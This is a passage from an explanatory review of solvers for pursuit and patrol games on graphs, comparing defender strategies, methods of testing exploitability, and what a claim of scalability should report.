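| NSGZero | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| NSG-NFSP | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| CFR-MIX | 0.21 | 0.23 | – | – | – |

The grids are useful because their best possible scores are known. On one of them, the attacker has two exits worth trying and only one defender can reach either in time, so the defenders can win half the time at best. Two solvers come close to the best score on both grids. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that CFR-MIX does badly because it splits the team's strategy into separate strategies. No best possible score is given for the city maps, so the zeros for Times Square could mean either that all four solvers failed or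 that nobody could have stopped the attacker.

GraphChase also speeds up training. Compared with the original code for Pretrained PSRO, it plays 1.4 times as many games per second and finds best responses almost twice as fast. The solvers still need about as many games to learn, and they stall on larger grids because they list every route.

The trained defenders performed much worse when the game changed. On a grid where they could win every time, doubling the time limit cut the score of Pretrained PSRO from 0.996 to 0.08, and random travel times cut it from 0.98 to 0.11. The other solvers also lost more than half of their scores in these tests. Part of the loss may be unavoidable, since a longer game gives the attacker more routes. The researchers did not compute the best possible score for the changed games.

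A test on a map of Mumbai with real travel times shows why every comparison should include a simple rule. A trained defender caught none of 1,000 attackers who drove to the nearest exit, while a rule that sends each defender to the most threatened exit he can reach caught all of them. Against a trained attacker, however, the rule succeeded only 3 per cent of the time, and the trained defender 2 per cent.

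### One network for many maps

The 2025 method of Lu and colleagues does most of its computation before the chase. They made 152 training maps, solved the chase exactly on each, and trained one network on all of them to play against the attacker from the exact solution. No strategy can exploit that attacker, so the network couldn't succeed by specialising in one opponent's habits. They also trained the network to favour the moves that the defenders make in the exact solution. For each location, the network receives the distances to all players, so it can handle a map of any shape.

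They then tested two defenders on ten new maps, without further training. On these maps, defenders who play the exact solution always catch an attacker who also plays it. Defenders controlled by the network caught this attacker between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, while defenders who took the shortest path towards him succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time on eight of the ten maps.

Training the network took about 50 hours on two graphics processors. For one fixed map with two defenders, the exact solution is better and takes less computation. The network helps when the map keeps changing, because recomputing the exact solution for 1,000 locations after each road closure takes over 2 minutes, while a network can respond in about 0.01 seconds.

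The network can also do better than the backward calculation where the defenders need to be unpredictable. The calculation gives them a fixed move in every arrangement, which is optimal only if some equilibrium needs no randomness. On a map with a few very well-connected locations, where two defenders can't be sure of catching the attacker, the calculated strategy caught him 10 per cent of the time and the network caught him 44 per cent of the time.

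With five defenders and eight exits, the network scored 0.64 on a grid and 0.65 on the Scotland Yard map without training on either. Grasper was the only older solver to match this, which it did on Scotland Yard after ten minutes of extra training. However, the older solvers' scores come from the original Grasper study, and Lu and colleagues could not reproduce its exact rules for choosing starting positions, so the two sets of scores are not from the same games.

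*R2PS* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to defenders who can see only two steps ahead. The defenders keep a list of the locations where the attacker could be. At each step, they add neighbouring locations to the list and remove those they can see are empty. Planning for the average over this list worked better than planning for the worst location on it, catching the attacker 87 per cent of the time instead of 47 on a map around the Sydney Opera House. When the list is long, some location on it is always far away, so defenders who plan for the worst tend to stay put.

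### Small games first, then search

Kumar and colleagues combine exact solutions with calculation during play:

1. Before the game, they solve the chase exactly for one defender and for two defenders on the same map.
2. At each turn, the program looks up to four moves ahead. It considers the joint moves that the small solutions suggest, along with shortest-path moves and some random ones.
3. To score a position at the end of this search, it assigns the defenders to small chases and adds up their known values.
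4. After up to 2,000 simulated continuations, it chooses a move. This takes about half a second.

On the Scotland Yard map, solving the chase for two defenders took 6.5 hours, and the game with four defenders has about 3,400 times as many arrangements. Without the two-defender solution, the score against the worst-case attacker route fell from about 0.7 to between 0.12 and 0.15.

The table compares this method with two GraphChase solvers in games with four defenders. On each map, the first score is for an attacker who takes the best of the shortest routes to the exits, and the second is for one who takes the best of all routes within the time limit.

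| Defenders | Scotland Yard, shortest routes | Scotland Yard, all routes | Atlanta, shortest routes | Atlanta, all routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained PSRO | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| NSGZero | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small solutions without search | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Small solutions with search (two variants) | 0.82–0.96 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.87–0.94 |

The two older solvers had trained against attackers who take shortest routes, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that they learned to stop only such attackers. GraphChase's scoring can hide this weakness. It samples several routes to each exit, averages the defenders' results for each exit, and reports the lowest average. If the defenders stop the attacker on nine of ten routes to an exit, that exit's average is 0.9, although an attacker who knows the tenth route always escapes. NSGZero scored 1.00 on Scotland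 Yard in GraphChase and 0.00 in Kumar and colleagues' test, with the same time limit.

An attacker who watches the defenders can change his route, so even the best fixed route may not be the best attack. On a difficult 7 × 7 grid, the two search variants scored 0.46 and 0.40 against the best fixed route, but as little as 0.07 and 0.11 against an attacker who used the same kind of search.

### Why a learned attacker can mislead

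A strategy's exploitability is how far its guarantee falls short of the value of the game. If the value is 0.6 and a defender guarantees only 0.5, his exploitability is 0.1. Calculating it exactly requires the attacker's exact best response. A weaker attacker does less damage, so testing against one overstates protection and understates exploitability. For example, the coin-flip patrol on the line A–X–B has a protection value of 1/2, but testing it against an attacker who strikes at random times would give 0.75.

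*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compared learned best responses with exact ones. In two small card and dice games, the learned responses won between 86 and almost 100 per cent of what an exact best response would win. In a large poker game, they won only 69 per cent of that amount against a player who always calls, while a simple poker method that looks one move ahead won 99 per cent. Against a player who acts at random, the learned response won 99 per cent and the simple method only 65 per cent. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, treats the simple method's result as a lower bound on exploitability. Since the two methods miss different weaknesses, a careful test uses both and keeps the more damaging result.

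The two studies by Lu and colleagues show the same thing in pursuit games. Each tested its defenders against the attacker who plays optimally when everyone sees everything, and against an attacker trained to beat those particular defenders. The table shows how often the defenders succeeded.

| Defenders and map | Optimal attacker for full information | Attacker trained against these defenders |
|---|---|---|
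| Full sight, Sagrada Família | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Full sight, Sydney Opera House | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Full sight, The Bund | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Limited sight, Times Square | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Limited sight, Sydney Opera House | 0.95 | 0.31 |

When the defenders had full sight, the trained attacker was sometimes weaker than the other one. When their sight was limited, he was far stronger, because he could learn where they fail to look, while the other attacker plays as if they could see him. The lower figure in each row is the better estimate of the guarantee, but the true guarantee may be lower still.

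An exact test was probably feasible for the defenders with full sight. Their moves depend only on the current positions, and two defenders and an attacker can be arranged on 200 locations in 8 million ways. At 0.01 seconds per arrangement, a computer could record the network's response to all of them in about a day and then calculate the attacker's best response exactly. For a finite-memory patrol, a program like Regstar already calculates the best attack exactly each time it scores the patrol.

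When an exact test is impossible, a defender's strategy can be checked against an upper limit on the value of the game. Counting visits gives such a limit for patrols, and counting the roads that would cut off every route gives one for checkpoints. A strategy whose guaranteed score is close to the limit is close to optimal.

Timbers and colleagues add up both players' exploitability, which doesn't require knowing the value of the game. When the responses are learned, a small total can also mean that both responses were weak. Results from direct matches are even less reliable. In one of their small poker games, a trained player lost an average of 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium program, but an exact best response would have won about 2.4 per game against the trained player, slightly more than against a player who acts at random.

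### What a claim of scalability should include

A solver that handles a large map may have an easy problem or an untested strategy. A reader can expect the following from a study that claims to scale:

- The number of joint positions or routes, along with the number of locations. The test by Zhuang and colleagues on 10,000 junctions had one checkpoint that never moved, while four moving defenders on just 49 locations already have 13 million arrangements with the attacker.
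- A clear description of the attacker. He may be an exact best response, the best of all fixed routes, the best of a sample or a trained network, and he may or may not be able to react during play.
- Results on small games of the same kind with known values, as on the GraphChase grids.
- A simple rule and an upper limit on the large maps. For a patrol, the obvious rule is a round trip of the targets, which beat the gradient search on the airport map with 60 gates. Without an upper limit, a low score says little about the solver.
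- All the computing time. Half a second per move may follow hours of preparation for each map, and a network that responds instantly may have trained for days.
- Results for every map and for several training runs. An average over the ten maps of Lu and colleagues would hide that the network caught every attacker on one of them and only 60 per cent on another.
- A new best possible score whenever the map, the travel times or the time limit change, so that the reader can tell a fragile strategy from a harder game.
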